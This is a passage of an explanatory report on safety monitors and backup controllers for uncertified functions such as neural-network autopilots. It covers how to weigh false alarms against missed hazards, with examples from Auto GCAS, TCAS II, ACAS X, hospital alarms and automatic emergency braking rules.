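The standard is for aircraft with a "complex function", a main controller, such as a neural network, that has not gone through the usual aviation approval process. The designer surrounds it with four trusted components. An input manager checks incoming data, a safety monitor decides when to intervene, a recovery function is the backup controller, and a switch passes on the commands of whichever controller the monitor selects.

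The monitor and backup must meet a level of assurance that depends on the hazard. *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, explains the thinking behind the revision and gives the rule that both need the level required of the function they protect against. If a fault in the autopilot could destroy the aircraft, engineers must develop the monitor and backup to the highest level, even though the autopilot itself does not meet it.

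The monitor must detect behaviour that will take the aircraft out of its safe state, and intervene early enough for the backup to keep the aircraft within set limits. The designer has to count every delay, from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. The backup may use only data that the input manager has checked, and must have its commands ready when the monitor selects it. SOTER's simulated drone would have failed this last requirement, because its computer did not always run the backup in time.

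The designer also has to work out the conditions in which at least one monitor can detect the danger and at least one backup can deal with it. The aircraft may operate only in those conditions. For example, if the monitor works day and night but the only backup relies on a camera that needs daylight, the aircraft may fly only by day.

The standard separates the components by function but lets designers distribute them across hardware and software as they wish, so it does not itself require a separate computer. It suggests that multiple monitors may use different methods and inputs but does not require this. Designers must ensure that the system detects and handles failures of the monitor and backup, but the standard does not set a general rule for whether to intervene or do nothing.

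The input manager must check all data for consistency, including data from trusted sources. This rule is sensible given Flight 72, where the false angles came from a certified unit that had marked them as valid. But the A330 already compared its three units, and the error got through because the comparison method was flawed. A designer could formally meet the requirement and still make a similar mistake.

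The standard is more lenient about false alarms than about missed detections. It requires keeping the aircraft within its limits but only recommends setting the threshold to give "an acceptable false alarm rate", and the designer decides what rate is acceptable.

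## How is early intervention weighed against unnecessary interruption?

Choosing an acceptable false alarm rate is hard because a monitor with an earlier warning threshold catches more hazards but also interrupts the system more often when nothing is wrong.

### Moving the threshold

Suppose a monitor gives each situation a danger score. Harmless situations score 0 on average and hazardous ones score 3. Scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The two curves overlap, so no threshold separates the groups perfectly.

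| Threshold | False alarms | Missed detections | Missed detections with a better sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| 2.5 | 0.6% | 30.9% | 6.7% |

Lowering the threshold from 2 to 1 cuts missed detections from 15.9 to 2.3 per cent, but raises false alarms from 2.3 to 15.9 per cent. With the better sensor, hazardous situations score 4 on average, so a threshold of 2 keeps both error rates at 2.3 per cent. No threshold achieves this with the old sensor.

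Some false alarms can be prevented only by giving the monitor better information. Diack, Blundell and Li (2024), in *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness*, examined 315 alerts from a West African air traffic system that warns controllers when two aircraft are too close. Experts judged 313 of them false. In 229 cases the system had failed to align two position signals from a single aircraft, so it treated them as two aircraft in almost the same place. A lower distance threshold would not have prevented these alerts, because the apparent distance was close to zero.

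Better prediction also reduces both errors, and a monitor can sometimes improve its prediction just by waiting. *Hazard Avoidance Alerting with Markov Decision Processes* (Winder and Kuchar, 2004) gives the example of an aircraft flying towards a mountain. The autopilot may or may not be set to climb over it, and the monitor cannot determine which. If the planned climb would begin while there is still time for an emergency climb, the monitor can wait to see whether the aircraft climbs before issuing an alert. This avoids a false alarm without reducing safety. In practice there is rarely such a clear moment, so waiting usually carries some risk.

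A monitor can wait longer before intervening if its intervention works faster. In the wall example, brakes twice as strong cut the stopping distance from 8 metres to 4, so the monitor can wait another second for the main controller to brake by itself.

### Kuchar's curve

Engineers often describe a detector with a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the share of hazards it detects against its false alarm rate. This curve counts a detection as a success even if it comes too late to prevent the accident. It also leaves out accidents that the alarm causes, such as when a driver swerves to avoid a collision that was not going to happen and hits another car.

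In the 1990s James Kuchar of MIT developed the system operating characteristic (SOC) curve, which accounts for both problems. It compares two probabilities at the moment of the alert:

- **Vertical axis:** the probability that there will be no accident if the monitor alerts now.
- **Horizontal axis:** the probability that there would be no accident without an alert, which would make the alert unnecessary.

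Each possible alert can be plotted as a point, with the probability that the alert is unnecessary on the horizontal axis and the probability that it leads to a safe outcome on the vertical axis. When an aircraft starts on a path that will end in a collision, both probabilities are close to 1, because an alert would be safe but probably unnecessary. As the collision becomes more likely, the point moves left. If the monitor waits too long, the point also moves down, and both probabilities reach zero once the collision is unavoidable. The ideal alert is at the top left, where an accident is certain without the alert and impossible with it.

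On the diagonal, the chance of avoiding an accident is the same with or without an alert, so the alert makes no difference. Below it, the alert reduces that chance. For example, if an aircraft has a 95 per cent chance of avoiding an accident without an alert and a 90 per cent chance with one, the monitor should not issue an alert.

Winder and Kuchar (2000), in *Performance Evaluation of Evasion Maneuvers for Parallel Approach Collision Avoidance*, used the curve to study aircraft landing side by side on runways 2,500 feet apart. They simulated 36,270 encounters, and in most of them one aircraft strayed from its path. An experimental NASA system alerted the other pilot if the two aircraft could come within 550 feet of each other in the next 13 seconds. After an alert, the pilot either turned away while climbing or climbed straight ahead. The researchers counted any approach within 500 feet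 as a collision.

The false alarms were the same for both manoeuvres, but when the other aircraft had strayed, 25 per cent of them caused a collision if the pilot only climbed, compared with 0.66 per cent if the pilot also turned. Including real alarms, about 0.5 per cent of these encounters ended in a collision when the pilot only climbed, and 0.013 per cent when the pilot also turned.

The curve for the climb stayed close to the diagonal at every threshold, so that system was hardly better than none. These figures assume that pilots react within 2 seconds. With a reaction time of 11 seconds, almost the whole curve for the climb fell below the diagonal, while the turn still gave some benefit at the normal setting. The exact figures are uncertain because the researchers had little data on how aircraft really stray and had to invent paths. They also suspected that some of the apparent harm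 came from simulating only certain starting positions.

### The cost rule

To choose a point on the curve, the designer has to compare the costs of the two errors. Let *p* be the probability that a hazard will follow if the monitor does nothing. Let *C*miss be the cost of a missed detection and *C*false the cost of a false alarm. Doing nothing costs *p* × *C*miss on average. Intervening costs (1 − *p*) × *C*false, assuming that the intervention always works and that its cost is negligible when the hazard is real. Intervening is therefore cheaper when

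*p* × *C*miss > (1 − *p*) × *C*false,

which rearranges to

*p* > *C*false / (*C*false + *C*miss).

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the monitor should intervene whenever the probability of harm without intervention exceeds 1/1,001, or about 0.1 per cent. It should therefore intervene even when there is a 99.8 per cent chance that nothing would have happened.

The rule needs a correction if the intervention can fail or cause an accident. Let *r* be the probability of an accident after intervening, and suppose that each interruption costs *C*int whether or not the hazard was real. The monitor should intervene when

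*p* − *r* > *C*int / *C*miss.

On Kuchar's plot, the height of the point above the diagonal is *p* − *r*, where *p* is the probability of an accident without intervention and *r* is the probability with it. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as an interruption, and one intervention in 200 ends in an accident, the monitor should wait until *p* exceeds 0.6 per cent.

### When the costs are disputed or the miss is catastrophic

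People often disagree about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a factory manager thinks it is 100 times as bad and a safety inspector thinks it is 10,000 times as bad, their thresholds for intervening are about 1 per cent and 0.01 per cent. Working backwards from a proposed threshold can help. A threshold of 5 per cent makes sense only if a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. The manager and the inspector both think a miss is much worse than that, so they can agree that 5 per cent is too high without settling on an exact figure.

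Some choices do not depend on the cost ratio. In the runway simulations, turning while climbing led to fewer collisions than climbing alone, with the same false alarms, so it was better for any ratio, although it required more pilot training. Kuchar (1997), in *Collision alerting system evaluation methodology for ground vehicles*, proposed using SOC curves to choose a threshold and also to make comparisons like this one, between sensors and between swerving and braking.

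If a miss would be catastrophic, the rule may give a threshold too small to use. If a miss is considered a billion times worse than an unnecessary interruption, the monitor must intervene at a probability of about one in a billion, and few models can estimate such small probabilities reliably. Airbus's safety assessment, for example, underestimated the risk that led to the accident on Flight 72. Treating a miss as infinitely bad doesn't help either, because the threshold becomes zero and the monitor always stops the system from working.

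Designers can instead base the threshold on how safely the system could still escape the hazard. Winder and Kuchar describe systems that alert when the available escape manoeuvres are about to become less safe than some minimum. The Simplex architecture follows the same principle. This approach doesn't require designers to quantify the harm of a catastrophe, but it can cause many unnecessary interventions because it doesn't account for how likely the main controller is to avoid the hazard without help.

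### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate monitor gives mostly false alarms if hazards are rare. Suppose there is one real hazard in every 10,000 checks. The monitor detects 99 per cent of hazards and gives a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of harmless checks. In a million checks, the results are:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | 99 | 1 |
| No hazard | about 1,000 | about 998,900 |

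Suppose a monitor runs a million checks, 100 of which involve a real hazard. If it detects 99 of those hazards and raises false alarms on 0.1 per cent of the harmless checks, only 99 of its roughly 1,099 alarms, or 9 per cent, are real. Perfect detection would raise this share only to 9.1 per cent, because it would not reduce the number of false alarms. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01 per cent would raise it to about 50 per cent. If the false alarm rate stayed at 0.1 per cent but engineers made the monitored system safer, so that hazards were ten times rarer, only about 1 per cent of alarms would be real.

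A threshold can be right even if few of its alarms are real. If a miss does 1,000 times as much harm as a false alarm, intervention is justified when the probability of a real hazard is at least about 0.1 per cent, and 9 per cent is far above that. However, 9 per cent is an average, and the 0.1 per cent minimum applies to each alarm separately. If only 0.01 per cent of the alarms that barely cross the threshold are real, the designer should raise it to remove them.

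Similar figures occur in hospitals. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* reports that 66 per cent of 1,216 alarms recorded in intensive care were false. It also cites a study by Inokuchi and colleagues in which only 6.4 per cent of 11,591 alarms were clinically significant.

### Requiring several readings in a row

False alarms accumulate when a monitor checks often. At ten checks a second, a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent per check produces 36 false alarms an hour. If the errors are independent, the chance of no false alarm in the first 100 seconds is 37 per cent.

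A persistence filter makes the monitor wait until several consecutive readings have crossed the threshold. If the filter requires three readings and their errors are independent, the probability of a false alarm falls from one in a thousand to one in a billion, or about one false alarm in three years of continuous operation.

Waiting for two more readings delays intervention by 0.2 seconds. If the vehicle approaching the wall at 4 metres per second may be accelerating at 1 m/s² during that time, the threshold has to move from 8 metres to about 9.6. The filter can also miss more hazards, because a single low reading restarts the count. If each reading detects a hazard 99 per cent of the time, the first three all detect it only 97 per cent of the time.

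Real errors are rarely independent. A badly calibrated sensor can give the same wrong reading a hundred times in a row, and a persistence filter does nothing about that. The filter works best against brief disturbances, such as a patient moving a finger with an oxygen sensor clipped to it.

*Multi-parameter vital sign database to assist in alarm optimization* uses 94,575 hours of recordings from 3,430 hospital patients to estimate how many low-oxygen alarms different settings would produce. The table gives alarms per patient per day, depending on the oxygen saturation that triggers the alarm and how long it has to last:

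| Delay | Below 81% | Below 85% | Below 89% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 0.9 | 4.8 | 28.8 |
| 30 seconds | 0.7 | 3.7 | 22.8 |
| 40 seconds | 0.6 | 2.7 | 17.5 |

At a threshold of 85 per cent, doubling the alarm delay from 20 to 40 seconds removes 44 per cent of the alarms. This works because many alarms are short. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* found that 87 per cent of alarms in a Kenyan neonatal unit lasted 30 seconds or less.

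Whether to change the delay or the threshold depends on the measurement. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* estimates that an extra 10 seconds of delay could remove up to 55 per cent of slow-heartbeat alarms but only 11 per cent of low-blood-pressure alarms. Lowering the thresholds could remove up to 8 per cent of slow-heartbeat alarms and 68 per cent of low-blood-pressure alarms.

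These studies count all the alarms that a new setting would remove, some of which may be real. According to the surgical study, its data cannot show which patients would have got worse. A uniform setting may also be the wrong solution if a few patients cause most of the alarms. In *Retrospective analysis of pulse oximeter alarm settings in an intensive care unit*, 10 per cent of patients accounted for more than half of the alarms, which suggests adjusting the settings for each patient.

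### Why people stop responding

When a monitor only warns a person, false alarms can make that person less likely to respond to real ones. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect. A monitor that detects 99 per cent of hazards gives much less protection if its operator ignores half the alarms.

Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, tested the effect on 56 students in a simulated chemical plant. The students did mental arithmetic while an alarm system checked containers of the finished product. In all five groups, the system detected 80 per cent of bad containers and gave false alarms for 40 per cent of good ones. Only the proportion of bad containers differed, so the share of alarms that were real ranged from 10 to 90 per cent. The students practised with the system and were then shown its true error rates.

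In the second half of the experiment, students in the 10 per cent group responded to about 16 per cent of alarms. Those in the 70 and 90 per cent groups responded to almost all of them. Among the 35 students for whom at most half the alarms were real, 16 ignored more than nine alarms in ten.

Ignoring the alarms was often reasonable. A correct decision earned two points and a wrong one lost two, whether the student missed a real problem or responded to a false alarm. Because both errors carried the same penalty, responding was worthwhile only when an alarm was more than 50 per cent likely to be real. A student who knew that only 10 per cent of alarms were real did best to ignore them all, which also left more time for the arithmetic. In a real plant, where a miss may do far more harm than a false alarm, ignoring every alarm could be disastrous.

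In a second experiment, 80 other students could check whether an alarm was real before responding. Checking took about eight seconds, during which they could not do the arithmetic. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when only 10 per cent of alarms were real, the students checked most of the alarms and made the right decision 98 per cent of the time. The effect stayed small in a third experiment, where checking took about 14 seconds, but in a fourth, the workload from other tasks made a difference.

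Checking also reduced the number of arithmetic tasks students completed. Those in the three groups with the least reliable alarms averaged about 61, compared with 75 in the first experiment.

Air traffic controllers can check alerts against the aircraft on their screens. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) analysed 497 alerts at five US facilities and found that 47 per cent were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no slower to respond to real ones and did not miss more of them. They had often begun to resolve the conflict before the alert sounded. An unanswered alert is therefore weak evidence of a cry-wolf effect, since the controller may have already acted or seen that no action was necessary.

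These results come from only five facilities, and tolerance of false alerts may have limits. Diack and colleagues surveyed 26 controllers who worked with the system in which 313 of 315 alerts were false. About 73 per cent said they analysed an alert before acknowledging it, but the other 27 per cent simply suppressed it. The same share, 73 per cent, said the false alerts increased their workload. No alert in the study was linked to an actual incident, possibly because the controllers had other, more accurate warnings.

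An assessment of false alarms should include their effect on later responses, which is difficult to measure in advance. In Winder and Kuchar's runway simulations, pilots obeyed every alert, however many false ones the system gave. Real pilots might stop obeying, so Winder and Kuchar considered their safety results unusable for settings that would often produce false alarms during normal landings.

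### Warning a person or acting automatically

Automatic intervention does not depend on anyone's attention, which can matter for people with type 1 diabetes who use insulin pumps. Too much insulin can cause dangerously low blood sugar, and many people sleep through the alarm. *Type 1 Diabetes Hypoglycemia Prediction Algorithms* describes a study by Chase and colleagues in which 71 per cent of 40 patients did not react to alerts during the night. Like the F-16 pilot over Arizona, some patients may be unconscious by then.

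*Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes* describes a commercial pump that sounds an alarm and, if the patient does not respond, stops delivering insulin for up to two hours. Stopping insulin after a false alarm can raise blood sugar too far, but the article reports only mild effects. Because the pump acts only after detecting low blood sugar, it makes episodes less severe but does not prevent them.

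A later pump stops insulin based on a prediction. According to *Severe Hypoglycemia*, it usually does so when blood sugar is within 70 milligrams per decilitre of the patient's lower limit and is forecast to be within 20 of it in 30 minutes. *Utility and precision evidence of technology*, a systematic review, found 11 studies of automatic suspension with 1,130 participants. Ten were randomised trials, though manufacturers funded or supplied most of the studies.

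Automatic systems still have to balance missed hazards against false alarms. Chase and colleagues' system stopped the pump when enough of its five prediction methods agreed. Requiring three methods to agree instead of two reduced false alarms but lowered sensitivity from 84 to 60 per cent.

A false warning usually does less harm than a false intervention, because a person can check it and carry on, an option the pilots of Flight 72 did not have. Weighing this harm against that of a missed hazard therefore allows a lower threshold for warnings. If the harm is rated at 1,000 for a missed hazard, 50 for an unnecessary automatic stop and 1 for an unnecessary warning, the monitor should warn when the probability of a hazard reaches 0.1 per cent and stop the system when it reaches 4.8 per cent.

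But a warning is useful only if the person has time to respond, whether they are driving a vehicle or approving an AI agent's actions. A driver who takes 2 seconds to react at 4 metres per second travels 8 metres before braking. In the wall example, the warning has to come at least 16 metres from the wall, while automatic braking can wait until 8 metres. At 16 metres it is harder to predict whether the vehicle will hit the wall, so the warning system will give more false alarms.

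## What has experience with aircraft and cars shown about this trade-off?

Engineers have set the collision-prevention monitors in fighter jets, airliners and cars to act at very different times. The F-16's Auto GCAS takes control less than a second before the point of no return. TCAS II, used on airliners, tells the pilot to climb or descend up to 35 seconds before two aircraft would be closest. Automatic emergency braking in a car usually acts a second or two before impact.

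### Why preventing the crash comes third

Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they have passed out, lost their sense of which way is up, or concentrated too hard on a target. According to AFRL, the US Air Force's research laboratory, ground collisions account for roughly half of all F-16 losses and 75 per cent of pilot deaths. Preventing them is the whole purpose of Auto GCAS, yet it ranks last among the system's three design principles, which Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, give in order:

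1. Do no harm to the pilot or the aircraft.
2. Do not impede the mission.
3. Avoid collision with the ground.

The first principle guards against accidents like the one on Qantas Flight 72, where the protection caused all the injuries. The second is needed because F-16 pilots fly low and dive at targets as part of their job, and a monitor that intervened at every approach to the ground would stop them from doing it. The requirements for not interfering in Hobbs and colleagues' work include a protection level that the pilot can select.

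There is also a safety argument for this order, because pilots can switch Auto GCAS off. Its designers aimed to prevent up to 98 per cent of the ground collisions in the historical record. If pilots found it annoying and turned it off on half of their dangerous flights, it would prevent only 49 per cent. A less sensitive version that pilots left on would be much safer, even if it prevented only 90 per cent.

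Earlier systems only warned the pilot. Lyons and colleagues report that these systems produced false alarms, and that even an alert pilot might misread the warning or fly the escape maneuver badly.

### Time available

To avoid interfering, the designers had to find out when pilots would consider a recovery too early. Test pilots flew towards terrain in various conditions and pulled up by hand at their own comfort limit. They then rated their anxiety, which helped identify runs where they had pulled up sooner or later than they meant to.

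The useful measure turned out to be the time available before the point of no return, which is the last moment at which a full recovery would just clear the ground. Lyons and colleagues use the term "nuisance budget" for the period between the moment when a recovery stops being a nuisance and the point of no return. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that pilots did not want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds. It describes this as time from impact, but 1.5 seconds before impact would be too late to recover from a steep dive.

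Suppose an F-16 is diving at 200 metres per second with its wings level, and a 5-g pull bends its path into an arc with a radius of about 1,000 metres. Ignoring delays, the figures are:

| Dive angle | Height lost in the pull-up | Time to impact when the pull-up must start | Height 1.5 seconds before that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 15 m | 0.4 s | 67 m |
| 30° | 134 m | 1.3 s | 284 m |
| 60° | 500 m | 2.9 s | 760 m |

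Earlier attempts to define a nuisance used height above the ground, but the table shows why no single height works for every dive. A threshold of 500 metres is barely high enough for the steepest dive, yet in the shallowest it would trigger a recovery more than 12 seconds before the pilot would want to pull up. A threshold of 1.5 seconds of time available adjusts to both dives.

Auto GCAS waits longer than that. According to the magazine, its designers set it to activate with 0.25 to 0.8 seconds available, which gives an alert pilot time to pull up first. The remaining time has to cover errors in the terrain map, the aircraft's position and the predicted path. In the 60-degree dive, the aircraft loses about 43 metres of height in 0.25 seconds.

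Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* describes the recovery as an abrupt roll to upright and a pull of about 5 g. Pilots prefer this to a gentle recovery, and *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) reports a consensus that a nuisance-free recovery is "timely and aggressive". A gentler recovery would have to start earlier. If the pull bent the flight path half as sharply, the aircraft would lose twice as much height, and in the 30-degree dive the recovery would have to start 1.3 seconds earlier, using up nearly all of the 1.5-second budget.

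The 1.5-second figure is approximate. Lyons and colleagues found that pilots leave themselves more room when visibility is poor, the air is rough or the aircraft's attitude is changing quickly. A monitor whose threshold suits a pilot on a clear day will therefore intervene later than the same pilot would want in cloud.

### The May 2016 rescue and the wider record

In an account published by Air Force Reserve Command, the student who passed out over Arizona said he normally gets tunnel vision when pulling hard, but had no such warning that day. He woke to his instructor's voice, saw the ground approaching and began to pull up, but Auto GCAS had already started the recovery.

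The aircraft recovered at about 3,000 feet, which was high for Auto GCAS. Space Daily's *NASA Supported Collision Avoidance System Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* explains that the engine was at full afterburner and the system assumed it would stay there, with the pilot still unconscious. The aircraft needed more height to recover under those assumptions, so the system began the manoeuvre earlier, an adjustment that a fixed height threshold could not have made.

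This was the fourth confirmed rescue, less than two years after Auto GCAS entered service. Such rescues are unusually good evidence because there is little doubt that a diving aircraft with an unconscious pilot would have crashed. The longer-term figures are forecasts. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* projects that the company's family of ground and air collision systems will save 34 aircraft, 25 pilots and $2.3 billion over 15 years.

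The evidence on nuisance interventions is weaker. Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that they trusted the system mainly because it could avoid false alarms. The pilots also liked the manoeuvre because they had learned it in training. But test pilots had seen the system's reliability for themselves, and the interviews do not show how often pilots in ordinary squadrons experience a nuisance recovery or switch the system off.

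Pilots can also trust a monitor too much. Two arrows on the pilot's display move towards each other as a recovery approaches and meet when it is about to start. Test pilots found the arrows helpful, but Lyons and colleagues warn that a pilot could also use them to fly closer to the ground than before, relying on the monitor as a combat tool. This would undermine the design, which assumes that pilots fly as they did without the monitor.

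### TCAS II and its thresholds

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes the traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS) as the most common form of airborne collision avoidance. TCAS detects nearby aircraft without ground equipment. One version, TCAS II, first gives a traffic advisory, which tells the pilots to look out for another aircraft. If the danger continues, it gives a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "climb" or "descend".

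Like Auto GCAS, TCAS II measures danger in time. It divides the distance between the two aircraft by the speed at which they are closing, which gives the approximate time to closest approach. The thresholds in version 7.1 depend on altitude:

| Altitude | Traffic advisory | Resolution advisory |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 2,350 feet above ground | 25 s | 15 s |
| Up to 5,000 feet | 30 s | 20 s |
| 5,000 to 10,000 feet | 40 s | 25 s |
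| 10,000 to 20,000 feet | 45 s | 30 s |
| Above 20,000 feet | 48 s | 35 s |

TCAS II uses shorter warning thresholds at low altitude because aircraft near airports routinely fly close together, and longer thresholds would produce too many unneeded alerts. Below about 1,000 feet, it gives no resolution advisories.

Time alone is a poor measure when one aircraft slowly catches up with another. At a closing speed of 60 knots, aircraft 35 seconds from collision are less than 0.6 nautical miles apart, and a small turn could close that gap quickly. TCAS II therefore also uses a minimum distance, which is 1.1 nautical miles at high altitude.

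TCAS has to warn early because a pilot flies the manoeuvre. It is designed for a pilot who takes five seconds to respond and then pulls up gently, at a quarter of a g, into a climb of 1,500 feet per minute. An aircraft in level flight gains about 460 feet by closest approach if the advisory comes 25 seconds before, and about 210 feet if it comes 15 seconds before. The other aircraft usually has TCAS too, and the two systems coordinate so that one crew climbs while the other descends.

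### Alerts that nobody needed

At these time scales, TCAS II often cannot distinguish a collision course from normal traffic. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute (50 feet per second), and air traffic control has told its crew to level off 1,000 feet below another aircraft. Between 5,000 and 10,000 feet, TCAS II may alert the crew when they are 25 seconds from the other aircraft's altitude. They are then 1,250 feet below it, with 250 feet left to climb. The climb is safe, but TCAS II has no access to the crew's instructions and assumes the climb will continue.

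Pilots can prevent this alert by climbing more slowly. At 1,500 feet per minute, the aircraft would cross the 25-second threshold only 625 feet below the other one, and it levels off before getting that close. Aviation authorities therefore advise crews to climb or descend at less than 1,500 feet per minute over the last 1,000 feet before levelling off. This advice reduces false alarms by changing how the monitored aircraft is flown, without changing the monitor.

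### How ACAS X chooses when to alert

ACAS X, the newer generation, accounts for the chance that the other aircraft will level off. Its designers assign a penalty to each undesirable outcome. A near mid-air collision, where two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, has by far the largest penalty. An alert has a much smaller one, and strengthening or reversing an instruction adds further penalties. A probability model describes how the aircraft may move. A computer then works backwards from closest approach to find the action with the lowest expected penalty in each situation, and stores the results in a table that the aircraft consults during flight. Winder and Kuchar used the same kind of model in their 2004 work on alerting.

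As an example of the calculation, suppose an aircraft is climbing towards another, and an alert carries a penalty of 1 and a collision a penalty of 1,000. In each 10-second period, the climbing aircraft has a 50 per cent chance of levelling off, which ends the danger. If it is still climbing 10 seconds before closest approach and nobody acts, the chance of a collision is 30 per cent.

| Time to closest approach | Chance of collision after an alert | Cost of alerting now | Cost of waiting |
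|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 5% | 51 | 300 |
| 20 s | 0.2% | 3 | 25.5 |
| 30 s | 0.1% | 2 | 1.5 |

The bottom row depends on the ones above it. At 10 seconds, alerting clearly has the lower penalty. At 20 seconds, waiting leads to the 10-second situation half the time, so its expected penalty is half of 51, and alerting is again better. At 30 seconds, the expected penalty for waiting is half of 3, which is less than the penalty for alerting, so the monitor should wait. Half of these encounters then end without an alert. If the chance of levelling off were only 20 per cent, the expected penalty for waiting at 30 seconds would be 2.4, and the monitor should alert at once.

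ACAS X applies the cost rule from the previous section but also accounts for the monitor's ability to decide again later. In its developers' simulations, better prediction allowed it to produce fewer alerts than TCAS II while also reducing the risk of collision. The stated costs are less objective than they look because the developers repeatedly adjusted them until pilots and controllers found the resulting alerts acceptable.

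### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) usually sounds a warning when a collision is close, then applies the brakes if the driver does not respond enough. In 2016, 20 carmakers voluntarily committed to fitting it to at least 95 per cent of their light vehicles in the United States. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, reports in *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) that the carmakers have now met the last target, for vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds.

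The commitment set a low standard, since a system could qualify by cutting the car's speed by 10 miles per hour in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 miles per hour. Even so, AEB has substantially reduced crashes. Cicchino (2017), in *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems in reducing front-to-rear crash rates*, compared police-reported crashes in 22 US states between cars with these optional systems and cars of the same models bought without them. Cars with only a warning ran into the vehicle in front 27 per cent less often, and those that also had automatic braking did so 50 per cent less often.

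Buyers of a safety feature may drive more carefully than other buyers, and the statistical controls may not fully remove this difference. But it would affect both groups of equipped cars, so it cannot easily explain why automatic braking did so much better than the warning alone. A 2025 analysis by the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, which combines data from carmakers and the US government, found a similar effect. Automatic braking reduced front-to-rear crashes by 46 per cent in cars from model years 2015 to 2017 and by 52 per cent in those from 2021 to 2023.

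### Braking for no reason

A car that brakes suddenly on an empty road may be hit from behind. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has investigated several models for braking this way. Carrier Management (2024) describes an investigation of about 3 million Hondas, for which NHTSA had received 2,876 complaints and reports of 47 crashes and 93 incidents with injuries. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* covers another 295,125 Hondas, with 475 reported incidents and three crashes.

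These figures amount to about one complaint per 1,000 cars in the larger probe, and one reported crash per 64,000. Neither is a reliable false alarm rate, because many drivers never report a brief, unexplained braking, and some who do may be describing a correct intervention to avoid something they had not seen.

As a rough comparison, suppose one car in 200 would rear-end another vehicle each year without AEB. In a fleet of 3 million, that is 15,000 crashes a year. If AEB halves that number, it prevents 7,500 crashes a year. Even if false braking caused ten times the 47 crashes reported over several years, AEB would prevent far more crashes than it caused. False braking is still not acceptable, because the crashes it causes are avoidable if a software change can remove it without weakening AEB's response to real hazards.

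NHTSA's investigation of Tesla suggests that such changes can work. According to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026), there were about 300 incident reports when the investigation opened. Tesla released software updates to address the problem in early 2022, and reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. NHTSA closed the case because the demonstrated hazard was low, finding that the cars stayed in their lanes and did not slow enough to cause rear-end collisions. AEB may not have caused all the unexpected deceleration in these reports, and owners may also have become less inclined to complain.

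### What FMVSS 127 requires

In 2024 NHTSA issued a binding rule, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127, which is much stricter than the voluntary commitment. eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* requires a car to avoid touching a stationary vehicle at up to 80 kilometres per hour if the driver does not brake, and at up to 100 kilometres per hour if the driver brakes moderately about a second after the warning. It also includes tests with adult and child pedestrian dummies, some in darkness.

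The rule has two tests for false activation, both at 80 kilometres per hour. In one, the car drives over a steel plate of the kind that covers roadworks. In the other, it drives through a gap of about 4.5 metres between two parked cars. Testers run each test with and without the driver braking. The car fails if AEB adds 0.25 g or more to whatever braking the driver applies. Braking just below this limit for one second would slow the car by almost 9 kilometres per hour.

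These tests can reveal that a system confuses a metal plate with a car, but they cannot measure how often it brakes for no reason in ordinary traffic. A fault that affects one car in 1,000 over several years will almost certainly not appear in a few runs on a dry test track in daylight. The 2024 rule, available on the US government's govinfo site, discusses two alternatives to these tests: requiring manufacturers to document how they developed the system, and requiring cars to store data. Stored data would reveal more about rare faults, since investigators could see what the car detected before it braked.

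Nuisance interventions are also harder to prevent when a monitor tries to avoid contact at high speed. Suppose a car can brake at 9 m/s² and a driver needs 0.9 seconds to swerve around an obstacle. At 40 kilometres per hour, the car must start braking 0.6 seconds before impact, when it is already too late to swerve. At 80 kilometres per hour, it must start 1.2 seconds before impact, when the driver could still wait another 0.3 seconds and steer around the obstacle. Above about 58 kilometres per hour, a monitor that aims to stop the car in time has to brake for some drivers who are just about to swerve. If it waited until swerving was impossible, it could only reduce the speed of the crash.

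At the end of 2026, the automatic emergency braking rule still required most manufacturers to comply by 1 September 2029. On 24 November, NHTSA had proposed moving this date to 1 September 2031 (*Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*). Preliminary tests of 2025 models had shown that current systems do not consistently avoid contact at high speed and in low light. The agency also asked for data on false braking and its risks. The proposal was still open for comment at the end of the year.

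The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the proposed delay to the automatic emergency braking rule for new cars unnecessary and dangerous (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). The rule also faces a court challenge. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, an analysis by the law firm Nelson Mullins, reports that the court put the case on hold in February 2025 while the government reviewed the rule.

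### Three answers to the same problem

| | Auto GCAS | TCAS II | AEB under FMVSS 127 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who carries out the manoeuvre | the aircraft | the pilot | the car |
| When it starts | 0.25 to 0.8 s before the point of no return | 15 to 35 s before closest approach | about 1 to 2 s before impact |
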